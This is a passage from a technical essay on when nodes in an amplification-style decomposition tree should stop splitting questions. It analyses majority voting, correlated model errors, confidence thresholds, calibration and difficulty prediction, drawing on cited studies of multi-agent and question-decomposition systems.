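With 5% errors in the inputs and a 1% error rate in the gate, the chance that a majority of the three inputs is wrong is 3p² − 2p³, or 0.00725, and the output is wrong with chance 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or 1.7%. A second vote over three such outputs brings this down to 1.1%. More votes can't bring it below 1%, because a circuit can't be more reliable than its final component, as Sun (2025) notes in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*.

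Voting helps only if the output error is smaller than the input error p. The two are always equal at p = 1/2. Sun divides out that solution, which leaves the expression (1 − 2g)p² − (1 − 2g)p + g, where g is the gate's error rate. The vote reduces errors only where this expression is negative, which is possible only if (1 − 2g)² > 4g(1 − 2g), or g < 1/6. With a gate that errs 20% of the time, a vote over answers that are wrong 20% of the time is wrong 26% of the time. Even when g is below 1/6, a vote can increase errors if its inputs are already good. At g = 10%, it raises an error rate of 12% to 13%.

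One sixth is also the limit for whole trees. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that a tree of three-input gates of any kind can compute reliably if the gates' error rate is below one sixth but not if it is higher. "Reliably" means only that the root is right more often than wrong by some fixed margin. Above the limit, the root's answer approaches a coin toss as it depends on more inputs. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to gates with more inputs, for which the limit rises to 23% with five and 27% with seven.

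Von Neumann's circuit alternates levels that compute with levels that only correct errors, much as Christiano alternates his two steps. Its guarantee holds for gates that err less than 0.73% of the time, so it doesn't cover the nodes with a 1% error rate in the table above, although Hajek and Weller's result does.

### When copies share their mistakes

All of these results assume that parts fail independently. One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that it also requires a small chance of failure on every question. If a copy usually fails on a question, voting makes failure more likely. For example, if each copy gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, a vote of three is wrong 78% of the time and a vote of nine is wrong 90% of the time. The reader concluded that the scheme must be meant for failures of motive, which could affect a copy on any question, but wondered why such failures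 would be random.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves a general version of the objection. If some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote picks the right answer goes to zero as the number of votes grows.

An average error rate doesn't show whether copies tend to fail on the same questions. If copies err 5% of the time on every question, a vote of three lowers the error rate to 0.7%. But the average would also be about 5% if they failed 90% of the time on 4% of the questions and 1.5% of the time on the rest, and then the vote would lower it only to 4.0%. Shared errors make voting much less effective, although they help a node that needs every subanswer to be correct.

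*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives a rule of thumb for how much correlated errors reduce the value of repeated attempts. If the errors of any two attempts have correlation ρ, N attempts are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above about 3.3. The paper reports that the natural remedy, giving each attempt a different strategy, failed.

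The harm from voting is easiest to see when small models answer hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. These questions are far too hard for a node using such a model, so these shares are probably close to a worst case.

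Better models make fewer errors, but their errors are more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares two Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the larger model matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. Reasoning raised this rate for both models on all five benchmarks. It also cut the number of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right by a factor of 2.7, so voting lost little overall.

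Larger commercial models often make the same error when called again. In a test of AI systems that vote on people's behalf, *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) found that Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people it represented. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) found that three runs of Google's Gemini made the same misreadings on questions about video clips, and their majority vote scored 77.4, against 78.5 for a single call. On legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that voting over three identical calls changed the accuracy of four models by at most 0.41 percentage points. That test had only 30 items, but its result fits the others.

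Asking different models helps less than one might hope because they often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and the rate was higher for more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model was right on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

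Christiano's copies talk before they vote, which could make errors worse. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that large models in a group reach almost total consensus and correct very few errors, while small models stay more independent. If so, the copies should write down their answers before seeing each other's.

### Error growth in groups of agents

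Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured error growth in systems of up to four AI agents on six kinds of task, including financial analysis, web browsing and planning. In the "independent" systems, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the "centralised" systems, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. According to the paper's summary, errors grew 17.2-fold in the independent systems and 4.4-fold in the centralised ones.

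These figures estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. They don't mean that tasks failed 17 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* proves that combining n workers without checks multiplies the failure rate by at most n, if each worker is as reliable as a single agent and only the workers' errors cause failures.

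*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a limit of a fourfold increase in the failure rate for four agents, so 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that task failures rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and the independent systems 37.0%. Once the analysis accounted for other features of the systems, the measure that gave 17.2 had no significant link to performance.

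Coordination made the independent systems produce 58% more text than a single agent and the centralised ones 285% more, though the orchestrator used part of that extra text to hand out work rather than check it. Centralised systems did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, and 50% worse on a planning game whose steps depend on each other. All of these systems had a single level of delegation, so the results don't show how errors compound over several levels.

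### The price of another level

When each question splits into three and every answer must be correct, the error rate per node must fall by about two thirds for each level added to keep the overall error rate from rising. A majority vote among three copies cuts a 1% error rate 34-fold if their errors are independent and the votes are counted perfectly, which is enough for three further levels. If the copies share a fifth of their errors, however, no number of votes can cut the rate more than fivefold, which is enough for one further level but not two.

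Measured gains are smaller still. On the mathematics problems in Althoubi's study, voting over eight attempts removed only about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 answers to each of 150 questions from three models. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge of those answers would leave more than half of the errors. Neither method would remove enough errors to offset those added by one more level. Mistakes on the easy questions near the bottom of a good tree may be more random, so voting could remove more of them.

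Checking an answer by a different method can find errors that a second attempt by the same method would repeat. For example, a node can check 384 × 19 = 7,296 by dividing 7,296 by 19. But the check also takes calls, and a stopping rule has to include them in the number of calls that splitting takes.

In the first example of the previous section, a direct answer was right 70% of the time, and a split into three subquestions was right 81% of the time. If three copies perform every step of that split and their errors are independent, the split is right 97% of the time but takes 15 calls instead of five. When a call costs 1% of the value of a right answer, the extra checking is worthwhile. At 2%, the checked split is worth slightly less than a direct answer, and shared errors would lower its value further.

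## Can a node's confidence tell it when to stop?

A node can answer its question first and then use its confidence in that answer to decide whether to split. Evans and colleagues proposed such a rule for IDA under the heading "IDA, Fast and Slow". For every question, the system runs the fast distilled model and then decides whether to also run the slow amplified process. The slow process can make at most n calls to the same network. The system weighs the slow process's greater accuracy against the computation it uses, and the problem statement sets how much weight computation gets.

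The system could learn when to split a question through end-to-end training, or it could rely on the fast model's own confidence. Relying on confidence requires a calibrated model, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right. Its confidence would then show where distillation had failed, and the system could split those questions instead. The same signal could save work during training, since the slow process doesn't need to run on a class of questions that the distilled model already answers perfectly.

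Evans and colleagues reported no results because they were proposing the project for others to carry out. They asked anyone who tried it to compare the rule with systems that use the same amount of computation on every question, and with simple heuristics that use more on harder ones.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the node has a direct answer that is right with chance p. Splitting would give a right answer with chance q and would take m further calls, each at a price k, measured as before in fractions of the value of a right answer. Stopping now is worth p and splitting is worth q − m·k, so the node should answer directly when

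p ≥ q − m·k

A split into two subquestions takes four further calls. The earlier inequality counted one fewer call for each split because the split replaced the direct answer, whereas here the node has already answered directly. If splitting is right 85% of the time and we deduct 2% of the value of a right answer for each call, the threshold is 0.85 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.77. With no deduction it would be 0.85, and with a 5% deduction per call it would be 0.65.

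The right threshold also depends on where the node sits, so a single threshold for the whole tree is only a rough approximation. A subanswer is useful only if the rest of the tree works. If the chance of that is w, splitting gains the root w·(q − p) rather than q − p, and the threshold becomes q − m·k/w. Suppose a root needs three subanswers, does its own part correctly 95% of the time and gets each subanswer right 95% of the time. For one of its children, w depends on the root's part and the other two subanswers, so it is 0.95³, or 0.86, and the threshold drops from 0.77 to 0.76. Four levels down in a tree of such nodes, w is 0.54 and the threshold is 0.70. But subquestions are usually easier, which raises the threshold. If splitting the child's question gave a right answer 98% of the time, the child's threshold would be 0.89.

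A designer can estimate q by running both processes on questions with known answers, which should be ones on which the model has similar confidence. An average over all questions may mislead, since a question the model gets wrong when answering directly may well be one it also gets wrong when splitting.

### What poor calibration costs

Suppose a node would answer 60 of 100 questions directly with confidence 0.9 and the other 40 with confidence 0.5. Splitting gives the right answer 85% of the time in both groups. With a threshold of 0.77, the node splits only the 40 doubtful questions. If its confidence is accurate, it gets 54 of the confident group and 34 of the doubtful group right, for a total of 88. If direct answers in the confident group are right only 70% of the time, the node makes the same decisions but gets 76 right.

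| Policy | Right answers, accurate confidence | Right answers, overconfident model | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 directly | 74 | 62 | 100 |
| Split only the 40 doubtful questions | 88 | 76 | 260 |
| Split all 100 without trying them first | 85 | 85 | 400 |

With a penalty of 2% per call, the threshold rule scores the equivalent of 82.8 right answers when the node's confidence is accurate, compared with 77 for splitting every question. With the overconfident model, the rule scores 70.8, so the node would do better to ignore its confidence and split every question.

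A common measure of this fault is the expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by group size. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which matches the 12 answers lost. But a calibration error matters to a stopping rule only if it puts answers on the wrong side of the threshold. If the confident group were right 80% of the time, the calibration error would be 0.06, but answering those questions directly would still be correct.

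Underconfidence lowers accuracy less but wastes more calls. If direct answers to the 40 doubtful questions were actually right 90% of the time, splitting them would reduce the number of right answers from 36 to 34 and use 160 calls.

Some of these faults are easy to repair by relabelling the scores. If a test on solved questions shows that answers given a confidence of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, a designer can relabel 0.9 as 0.7. Both groups then fall below the threshold, the node splits everything, and 85 answers are right. Relabelling can't help if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 74% of the time and reports 0.74 for every question is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold would make the node either answer every question directly or split every one.

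### Socratic Questioning

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Socratic Questioning*, applied a confidence rule at every node of a tree. Each node works as follows:

1. The model answers its question and states its confidence as high, medium or low. It may draw on hints, which are statements gathered from subquestions, although at first it has none.
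2. If its confidence is high, the node stops. The root returns the answer, and any other node makes one more call to rewrite its question and answer as a hint for the node above.
3. If its confidence is medium or low, the model writes a set of subquestions, and each goes through the same procedure one level further down.
4. The node adds the hints that come back to its own and tries its question again, which starts a new "turn".

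A node must also answer once it reaches a maximum depth or number of turns, because with only a confidence threshold, a node that never became confident would keep splitting.

The tests used ChatGPT on competition mathematics, physics, chemistry and logic, with 200 to 300 questions each. One baseline was chain of thought with self-consistency, using 20 attempts per question.

| Method | Average accuracy | Calls per question | Seconds per question |
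|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 45.0% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 20 chains of thought | 46.0% | 20 | 67 |
| Socratic Questioning, up to 2 turns | 50.5% | 9.2 | 34 |
| Socratic Questioning, up to 3 turns | 50.7% | 18.7 | 54 |

This is a fairer comparison than most, because splitting did better than the other method with fewer calls. Tree of Thoughts, another method, which explores a fixed number of alternative steps, took 31.1 calls and did worse than a direct answer. Xu and colleagues attribute the saving to the rule, because most of the questions needed few steps and the node stopped early on those. The two-turn version gained 5.5 points over a direct answer for about eight extra calls, so it is worthwhile only if a call costs less than about 0.7% of the value of a right answer.

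Allowing a third turn doubled the number of calls but barely improved average accuracy. It raised the number of right answers in mathematics from 23 to 35 out of 300, but accuracy fell slightly in physics and logic. One physics question shows how low confidence can do harm. Asked when sound travels slightly faster, the node chose "hot day", the right answer, on its second turn, but with only medium confidence. That answer stood when the node was limited to two turns, but when it was allowed a third, it collected more hints, about humidity and density, and switched to "none of these".

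The opposite fault was also common. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's overconfidence led it to ask few subquestions, and that the self-check often missed wrong answers. The number of hints ChatGPT used was also a poor guide to whether its answer was right. It used an average of 3.28 hints on questions it answered correctly and 3.68 on those it got wrong.

The prompt may be part of the cause. According to the paper, the prompt's worked examples label a right answer "high" if hints support it and "middle" if they don't, and label a wrong answer "low". These labels mix the chance of being right with the presence of evidence. In the prompt as printed, however, two correct answers without hints are labeled "low". A model that learned from these examples would become more confident as hints came in, whether or not the hints were true.

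The method also improved GPT-4's scores, from 80.2% to 85.7% in chemistry and from 70.3% to 75.3% in logic. GPT-4's baseline was a single chain of thought, though, so repeating the chain might have worked as well. Both models are now several generations old.

### Splitting only the doubtful questions

*Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler rule on questions about images. The model answers the question and keeps that answer if the probability it assigned to it is above a threshold. Otherwise the model writes one subquestion, answers it, and then answers the original question again with the subquestion and its answer in context. Splitting therefore takes four calls in total, compared with one when the model keeps its first answer.

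Khan and colleagues tested versions of BLIP-2, which combines image recognition with a language model. The larger version wrote its own subquestions for A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge. Splitting corrected 14% of its wrong answers but made 26% of its right answers wrong. About 53% of its direct answers were right, so splitting every question would have lowered its accuracy to about 46%, with 6.6 points gained from corrections and 14.0 lost to new errors.

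Those two rates give another way to find the threshold. Let f be the chance that a split fixes a wrong answer and i the chance that it spoils a right one. With confidence p, splitting gains (1 − p)·f and loses p·i, so before any price for calls it pays only when

p < f/(f + i)

With f = 0.14 and i = 0.26, the limit is 0.35, provided the rates are the same at every level of confidence. If each of the three extra calls is counted as a loss of 2 percentage points of accuracy, the limit falls to 0.20. A node with these rates should answer directly whenever its confidence is above the limit, even if its answer is probably wrong.

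With the best threshold, the model split only the 25% of A-OKVQA questions it was least confident about and gained 1.9 points over direct answers. That takes an average of 0.75 extra calls per question, so it is worthwhile if a call costs less than about 2.6% of the value of a right answer. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, only 23% of the model's direct answers were right, so splitting could turn fewer right answers wrong. By the same arithmetic, splitting every SLAKE question would have gained about 9 points. Splitting only the 42% it was least confident about gained 10.4.

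The best threshold on A-OKVQA was a probability of about 0.0005. Far more than one in 2,000 of the answers below it must have been right, so the model's probabilities were useless as estimates of how often it was right. They still ranked the questions well enough for a threshold found by trial to work. A threshold computed from the price of calls, like the 0.77 above, would have made the model split far too many questions.

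Some of the largest gains in the paper had little to do with confidence. On two other medical sets, the larger model's direct answers were right about 5% of the time, and splitting added more than 20 points. But at the best threshold, the model split 98% or 99% of the questions in most of those tests, so the rule barely distinguished between questions. On a test that pairs captions with pictures, the biggest gain came from subquestions written by a tiny model, many of which looked like gibberish. Khan and colleagues also report the highest gain from any threshold on each dataset, and a threshold chosen beforehand could at best equal that.

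### When subanswers raise confidence but not accuracy

After splitting, a node has both a direct answer and a new one, and it can keep the direct one if the new one looks worse. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering*, use confidence to decide both whether to split and which answer to keep. They score an answer by the lowest probability the model gave to any token (a word or piece of a word) in it, on the view that an answer is most likely to fail at its weakest point. If the direct answer scores above a first threshold, the system returns it. Otherwise the model writes and answers five subquestions, then answers the original question four times, each time using a different pair of subanswers. The highest-scoring of these four answers replaces the direct one only if its score is higher by a second threshold.

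The second threshold is there because of what Jang and colleagues call confidence inflation. Adding subanswers raised average confidence by 0.11, while accuracy fell by 0.3%. If a direct answer scores 0.60 and the answer after splitting scores 0.68, the rise of 0.08 is smaller than that average rise, which came with no gain in accuracy. Picking the answer with the higher score brought only a marginal improvement.

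With both thresholds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved by 1.7 to 5.7 points on all five benchmarks. Always using all five subanswers helped less on each, and on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, it lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 47.6%. GPT-4o gained 1.2 to 3.2 points on the three benchmarks used to test it. Fixed thresholds of 0.7 and 0.1 did nearly as well as thresholds tuned for each benchmark. But direct reasoning with 40 chains of thought was more accurate than this method on MMMU (56.6% against 51.9%), though less accurate on questions about long videos. The method split a question only once, so these results don't show how inflation affects a deeper tree.

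Confidence inflation is a problem for any node that answers again after splitting, as in Socratic Questioning. A score of 0.8 means something different after the subanswers arrive than it did before, so a threshold set for one stage will be wrong for the other.

Conversely, accuracy can rise while stated confidence stays the same. *TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that reads one more paragraph of evidence in each round and then answers again. When a Qwen model stated the highest confidence, 5 out of 5, its answer was right 44% of the time in the first round and 64% of the time in the fifth. To correct for this, the paper calibrated each round separately, on 100 solved questions per model. By the usual measure of error, this was slightly worse than one calibration for all rounds, but it produced better stopping decisions because errors far from the threshold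 don't affect whether the system stops.

### Where the number comes from

The model already computes the probability of its answer's tokens, so using it as a confidence signal takes little extra computation. Kieback and colleagues use the gap in log probability between the two most likely candidates for the answer's first token. In one test, this gap averaged 6.71 for right answers and 3.96 for wrong ones. But raw gaps don't compare well between models. Google's Gemma 4 had gaps at least twice as large as those of the two other models in the main test, Qwen 3.6 and Devstral Small 2, although it was by far the least accurate of the three when given only one paragraph to read. Calibration reversed the order. Some commercial services also hide token probabilities, and the first token of a long answer carries little information.

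You can ask a model how sure it is through any service. But in the same study, the models stated a confidence of 5 out of 5 in 96.5% of rounds, so a threshold on stated confidence could separate very few rounds from the rest. Kieback and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training that turns a raw model into an obliging assistant. When they changed the prompt to ask for the model's confidence before its answer, the share of fives fell to 63%, and a threshold on stated confidence became the best of the rules they tried. But the new prompt also made the answers worse, because the model declined to answer more often.

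Stated confidence did much better in *Calibrated Confidence Is Hard to Beat*, a 2026 study of quiz questions whose clues arrive one after another. After each clue, the player decides whether to buzz in with an answer or wait. The study tested GPT-4o on 150 questions that people had written to be hard for machines. A one-line rule, to buzz when stated confidence passed a threshold, averaged 9.84 points per question. Three more elaborate rules were based on a theory of how primates make decisions, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary. One added up the agreement between repeated answers, another aimed for the best rate of reward, and the third took account of contradictions. They scored 7.41, 6.87 and 6.32.

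The study attributes the difference to calibration. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.051, while the agreement between its repeated answers had an error of 0.142, because samples soon settled on the same plausible but wrong name. As the previous section explained, voting fails when copies share mistakes. Shared mistakes also make a vote look more certain than it should.

This is good evidence that a simple threshold can work when the confidence score it uses is sound. It is weaker evidence about splitting, because the study tests when to answer. A player who waits gets a new, true clue from outside, whereas a node that splits gets answers from copies of the same model, which may raise its confidence even when they are wrong.

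The threshold still has to be high enough. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes another quiz system, whose developers began with lower thresholds. The system buzzed more often, but its precision and expected score fell substantially. It had often found the right general area but didn't have enough evidence to choose between close candidates.

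Measuring confidence by agreement between samples also takes extra calls. Five direct answers take four more calls than one, the same number as a split into two subquestions. If the node in the 100-question example sampled every question five times, it would make 660 calls instead of 260. With 2% of a right answer deducted for each call, its 88 right answers would be worth 74.8, less than the 77 from splitting everything. Voting over the five samples might recover some of that loss, but only where the errors were independent.

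A node that already has subanswers could also rate the evidence instead of the answer. *DualStake* (2026) compares the two ratings in AI agents that do research, across four models and eight benchmarks. Confidence in the answer barely separated right answers from wrong ones, while confidence in the evidence carried more information about whether the answer was right. Answer confidence sometimes ranked answers better, but the models' internal states suggested that it had no real advantage there. The experiments also indicate that a model's confidence in its answer depends more on its earlier rating of the evidence than on the answer it has just written. If that holds for amplification, a node should judge whether its subanswers are good enough to settle the question before it judges how sure it is of the result.

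### Stopping when the answer stops changing

A node can also check whether its answer changes as evidence comes in. Under the rule in *TASR*, the system stops at the first round in which the model repeats its previous answer and the calibrated probability that this answer is right exceeds 0.25. The system runs at least two rounds and at most five.

One question asked for the title of a 1979 film of a Shakespeare play in which the author of "Whale Nation" had a main part. The first paragraph was about the poet, and the model guessed *Titus Andronicus*, with a calibrated chance of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.25 alone, the system would have stopped there. The second paragraph described the film, and the model changed its answer to *The Tempest*, at 0.81. It gave the same answer in the third round, so the system stopped. The rule therefore required a third call that only confirmed the second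 answer.

Stability alone has the opposite weakness of sometimes stopping too early. In about 3% of cases, the model repeated a wrong answer before it had seen the paragraph it needed. The 0.25 threshold prevented about half of these early stops from ending in a wrong answer.

In the main test, the rule scored 57.4 with 3.13 calls per question, on a scale that measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced. Always reading three paragraphs scored 54.0, and always reading five scored 60.5. Most of the gain over three paragraphs came from Gemma, the weakest and most overconfident model, which improved by 8.6 points. Qwen gained 1.5 and Devstral 0.2. Kieback and colleagues had chosen the rule from 381 candidates using one model on one dataset, so it could have won by chance. They then tested it unchanged on the other 31 combinations of model, search method and dataset,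 and it never did significantly worse than always reading three paragraphs. Eight of those combinations used Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, on which the rule mostly matched the fixed budget with slightly fewer calls.

*State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more abstract test of stability. Its system keeps a graph of claims, open questions and the links between them. The system alternates between adding new evidence and tidying the graph, for example by dropping the weaker of two conflicting claims. At each step, it compares the graph it gets by adding evidence and then tidying with the one it would get in the reverse order. It stops once the difference has stayed small over several steps.

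The mathematics shows when a small difference near a settled state is informative and not an accident of the algebra. Guha and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional example. The test doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as they note, because a system that has settled on a mistake also passes it.

A stability rule for splitting would have the node ask its subquestions one at a time, answer the original question again after each reply, and stop once its answer repeats. This saves calls only if the answer settles early. With six subquestions, an ordinary split takes eight calls after the direct answer, while the stability rule takes five if the node stops after two subquestions and 13 if it goes through all six. The rule suits questions that a few subanswers can settle. When a node needs every subanswer, as in a long multiplication or a check of every part of a design, an answer that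 stays the same after two replies may still change after the sixth.

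## Can difficulty be judged in advance, or only by trying?

A confidence threshold helps only after a node has produced an answer. If the node could tell beforehand that a question was too hard, it could skip the direct answer and split at once. It might measure the question's size, for example in digits or pages, or predict from the wording whether a direct answer will work. Otherwise it has to try answering directly and split the question if that fails.

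### Counting digits, words and pages

Size is the easiest guide to use, because a simple program can measure it without calling the model. In the letter task described earlier, splitting began to work better than repeated direct answers somewhere between 10 and 20 words. A node could therefore answer lists of up to 15 words directly and cut longer ones in half. A list of 90 words would become lists of 45, then 22 or 23, then 11 or 12, where splitting would stop.

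A rule that splits questions until they are within a word limit always ends, because every split shortens the question by at least one word. With a limit of 15 words, a 90-word question takes three splits if each one halves its length, and 75 if each one removes a single word.

Size is often a poor guide to difficulty. Multiplying 1,000 by 1,000 involves twice as many digits as multiplying 87 by 96 but is much easier. Finding the date on the last page of a hundred-page contract is easier than interpreting a one-page contract with a clause that lawyers have argued over for years. Counting the people and places in a question has the same weakness. "Which is older, Oxford or Cambridge?" names two places and takes two lookups, while "Why did Rome fall?" names only one but is much harder to answer.

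A designer can use length to guarantee that the tree ends, even if a different test, such as the node's confidence, usually stops it much sooner.

The guarantee fails if a split doesn't shrink the task, which can happen even when the split looks sensible. *AtomTree* (2026), on planning for household robots, gives the example of putting a washed lettuce into the refrigerator. A natural plan is to clean the lettuce and then put the washed lettuce into the refrigerator, but the second step is worded just like the original task. A planner with no memory can't determine that the lettuce is already clean, so it may loop, splitting this step into cleaning and placing again and again. The number of steps remaining would be a good measure of size here, but the planner can compute it only with a record of completed actions, which *AtomTree* adds.

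### Micro-Act's complexity threshold

Huo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Micro-Act*, give a proof that a model's own sense of complexity can stop the splitting. Their system is designed for questions where retrieved documents contradict what the model learned in training. It writes out the model's own knowledge and compares it with the documents. If the material is too complex to compare at once, it splits the comparison into smaller ones.

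The proof gives the context a complexity score C_t after t turns. The system splits only while C_t is above a threshold τ, which stands for the complexity that the model can handle confidently. Each split shortens the context and narrows its subject, so Huo and colleagues assume that

C_(t+1) < C_t for every t

and conclude that the score must reach τ after finitely many turns.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a score that can take any real value can fall forever without reaching the threshold. Suppose τ = 1 and the score runs 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, with each drop half as large as the last. The score always stays above 1, so the system would never stop splitting.

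A stronger assumption would repair the proof. If every split lowered the score by at least 0.1, the score would fall from 2 to 1 in at most ten splits. If every split removed at least 10% of the score, seven splits would be enough. The proof would also work if the score were the length of the context in tokens, since that is a whole number.

Even the weaker assumption may not hold in practice. Each turn adds the model's latest thought, action and result to the history it reads, so its working context grows while the pieces being compared shrink. It is also unclear how to check the assumption, because Huo and colleagues call the score "latent" and their pseudocode tests complexity only with a yes/no condition, not a number that must decrease.

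Only the fixed limit on the number of turns, which Huo and colleagues add as a further safeguard, guarantees that the process ends. The gap in the proof doesn't affect their test results. On one collection of questions with conflicting evidence, GPT-4o answered 59.5% correctly with Micro-Act and 55.3% with the best earlier method. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved more, from 32.8% to 46.6%.

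### Predicting from the question

Much of the work on predicting difficulty comes from systems that look up documents before they answer. Their designers have to decide how much searching a question needs, which is close to deciding whether to split it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews these systems. One of them, Adaptive-RAG, uses a trained classifier to sort questions into three classes. It answers trivial questions directly, searches once for simple ones, and searches in several rounds for those that require connecting several facts.

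Adaptive-RAG's classifier is a smaller language model, so each prediction takes little compute. According to Kieback and colleagues, it learns from automatically derived complexity labels. They also point out that Adaptive-RAG chooses one strategy for the whole question and that such trained components typically need retraining for a new model or task. The need for retraining matters in IDA because every round of distillation makes the model better at direct answers. A classifier trained in an early round would keep sending questions to be split after the model had learned to answer them in one call.

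The model can also make the prediction itself. In what Tang and colleagues call self-knowledge routing, the system prompts the model to report whether it can answer without searching, and searches only if the reply is no. This also takes little compute, but they warn that models are bad at identifying the limits of their knowledge. Another system, Rowen, rephrases the question, translates it or sends it to other models, and searches if the answers conflict. Tang and colleagues consider this more robust, but it doesn't predict difficulty in advance, because the system has to answer the question several times first.

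RA-ISF, another system of this kind, splits a question only when neither the model's own knowledge nor the retrieved documents are enough to answer it. It therefore tries the steps that take less compute first. When only one fact is missing, the system can search for it instead of building a tree of subquestions. But if the model wrongly judges at the start that its own knowledge is enough, the system will neither search nor split.

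With all these methods, as Tang and colleagues explain, the system can't detect its own wrong predictions. If it puts too little effort into a question, it still returns an answer, but a worse one, and nothing in the answer shows that more effort would have helped. To find out, the system would have to run the path it didn't take.

### Asking whether a task is atomic

Some newer systems put this prediction at every node of a tree. *ROMA* (2026) presents a framework with four roles, each played by a language model:

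1. The Atomizer reads the task and decides whether it is "atomic", meaning that it needs no further splitting.
2. If it is atomic, the Executor carries it out directly.
3. If not, the Planner splits it into subtasks that should cover the whole task without overlapping. Each subtask then goes through the same procedure, starting with its own Atomizer.
4. The Aggregator checks the results of the subtasks, condenses them and passes a single result up.

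In the pseudocode for this loop, splitting ends only if the Atomizer eventually classifies every remaining task as atomic.

*ROMA* compares the framework, using the model GLM-4.6, with the same model given only a search tool:

| Test | GLM-4.6 with search | ROMA with GLM-4.6 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 (conflicting evidence on the web) | 14.5% | 45.9% | 31.4 |
| FRAMES (facts from several Wikipedia pages) | 71.2% | 82.3% | 11.1 |
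| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 91.9% | 93.9% | 2.0 |

The gain shrinks as the model alone gets better, which we would expect if splitting helps mainly with questions that a direct answer gets wrong. But these scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how often the Atomizer was right. A good result on SimpleQA could mean that it left easy questions whole, or that splitting them did little harm. The system also makes at least two calls for every task, one to judge it and one to carry it out, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. *ROMA* acknowledges that Atomizer failures can lead to redundant branches or missing subgoals.

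The Atomizer also uses many tokens, even though its verdicts are short. When ROMA wrote stories with DeepSeek-V3.1, the Atomizer read an average of 17,710 tokens per chapter and produced 130. The Executor, which wrote the story text, read 3,554 and produced 1,002. Judging whether to split therefore took almost four times as many tokens as writing the text, but less than a third of the time.

A fixed list of actions makes the judgment much easier. In *ReCAP* (2025), a planner keeps splitting the first subtask on its list until that subtask matches an action the environment allows. "Open the drawer" is a base case because the robot has such a command, so the planner doesn't need to estimate how hard it is. The action may still fail, for example if the drawer is locked. Open-ended questions have no such list of allowed answers, so amplification can't use this test in general.

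### Effort rules in deployed systems

In 2025, Anthropic met the same problem in a commercial product. Its research feature has a lead agent that plans an investigation and hands parts of it to subagents, which search at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes early versions that created 50 subagents for simple queries. Because the agents were bad at judging how much effort a task deserved, the developers wrote rules into the prompt:

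| Kind of query | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 agent | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | Possibly more than 10 subagents | No number given |

The lead agent still has to decide which kind of query it has received. The rules limit how much effort a wrong decision wastes, at least for the simpler kinds. If the lead agent mistakes a simple question for a comparison, it may use 20 to 60 tool calls instead of 3 to 10, but this is far less wasteful than creating 50 subagents. The lead agent can also revise its first estimate, because it reads the subagents' findings and creates more subagents if those findings leave gaps.

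Anthropic reports that a system with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. Its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, token use alone accounted for 80% of the differences in performance. So a good part of the 90.2% may come from reading more material, and a single agent given as many tokens might have closed some of the gap. Anthropic adds that the approach suits tasks with many independent parts but is a poor fit for most coding work.

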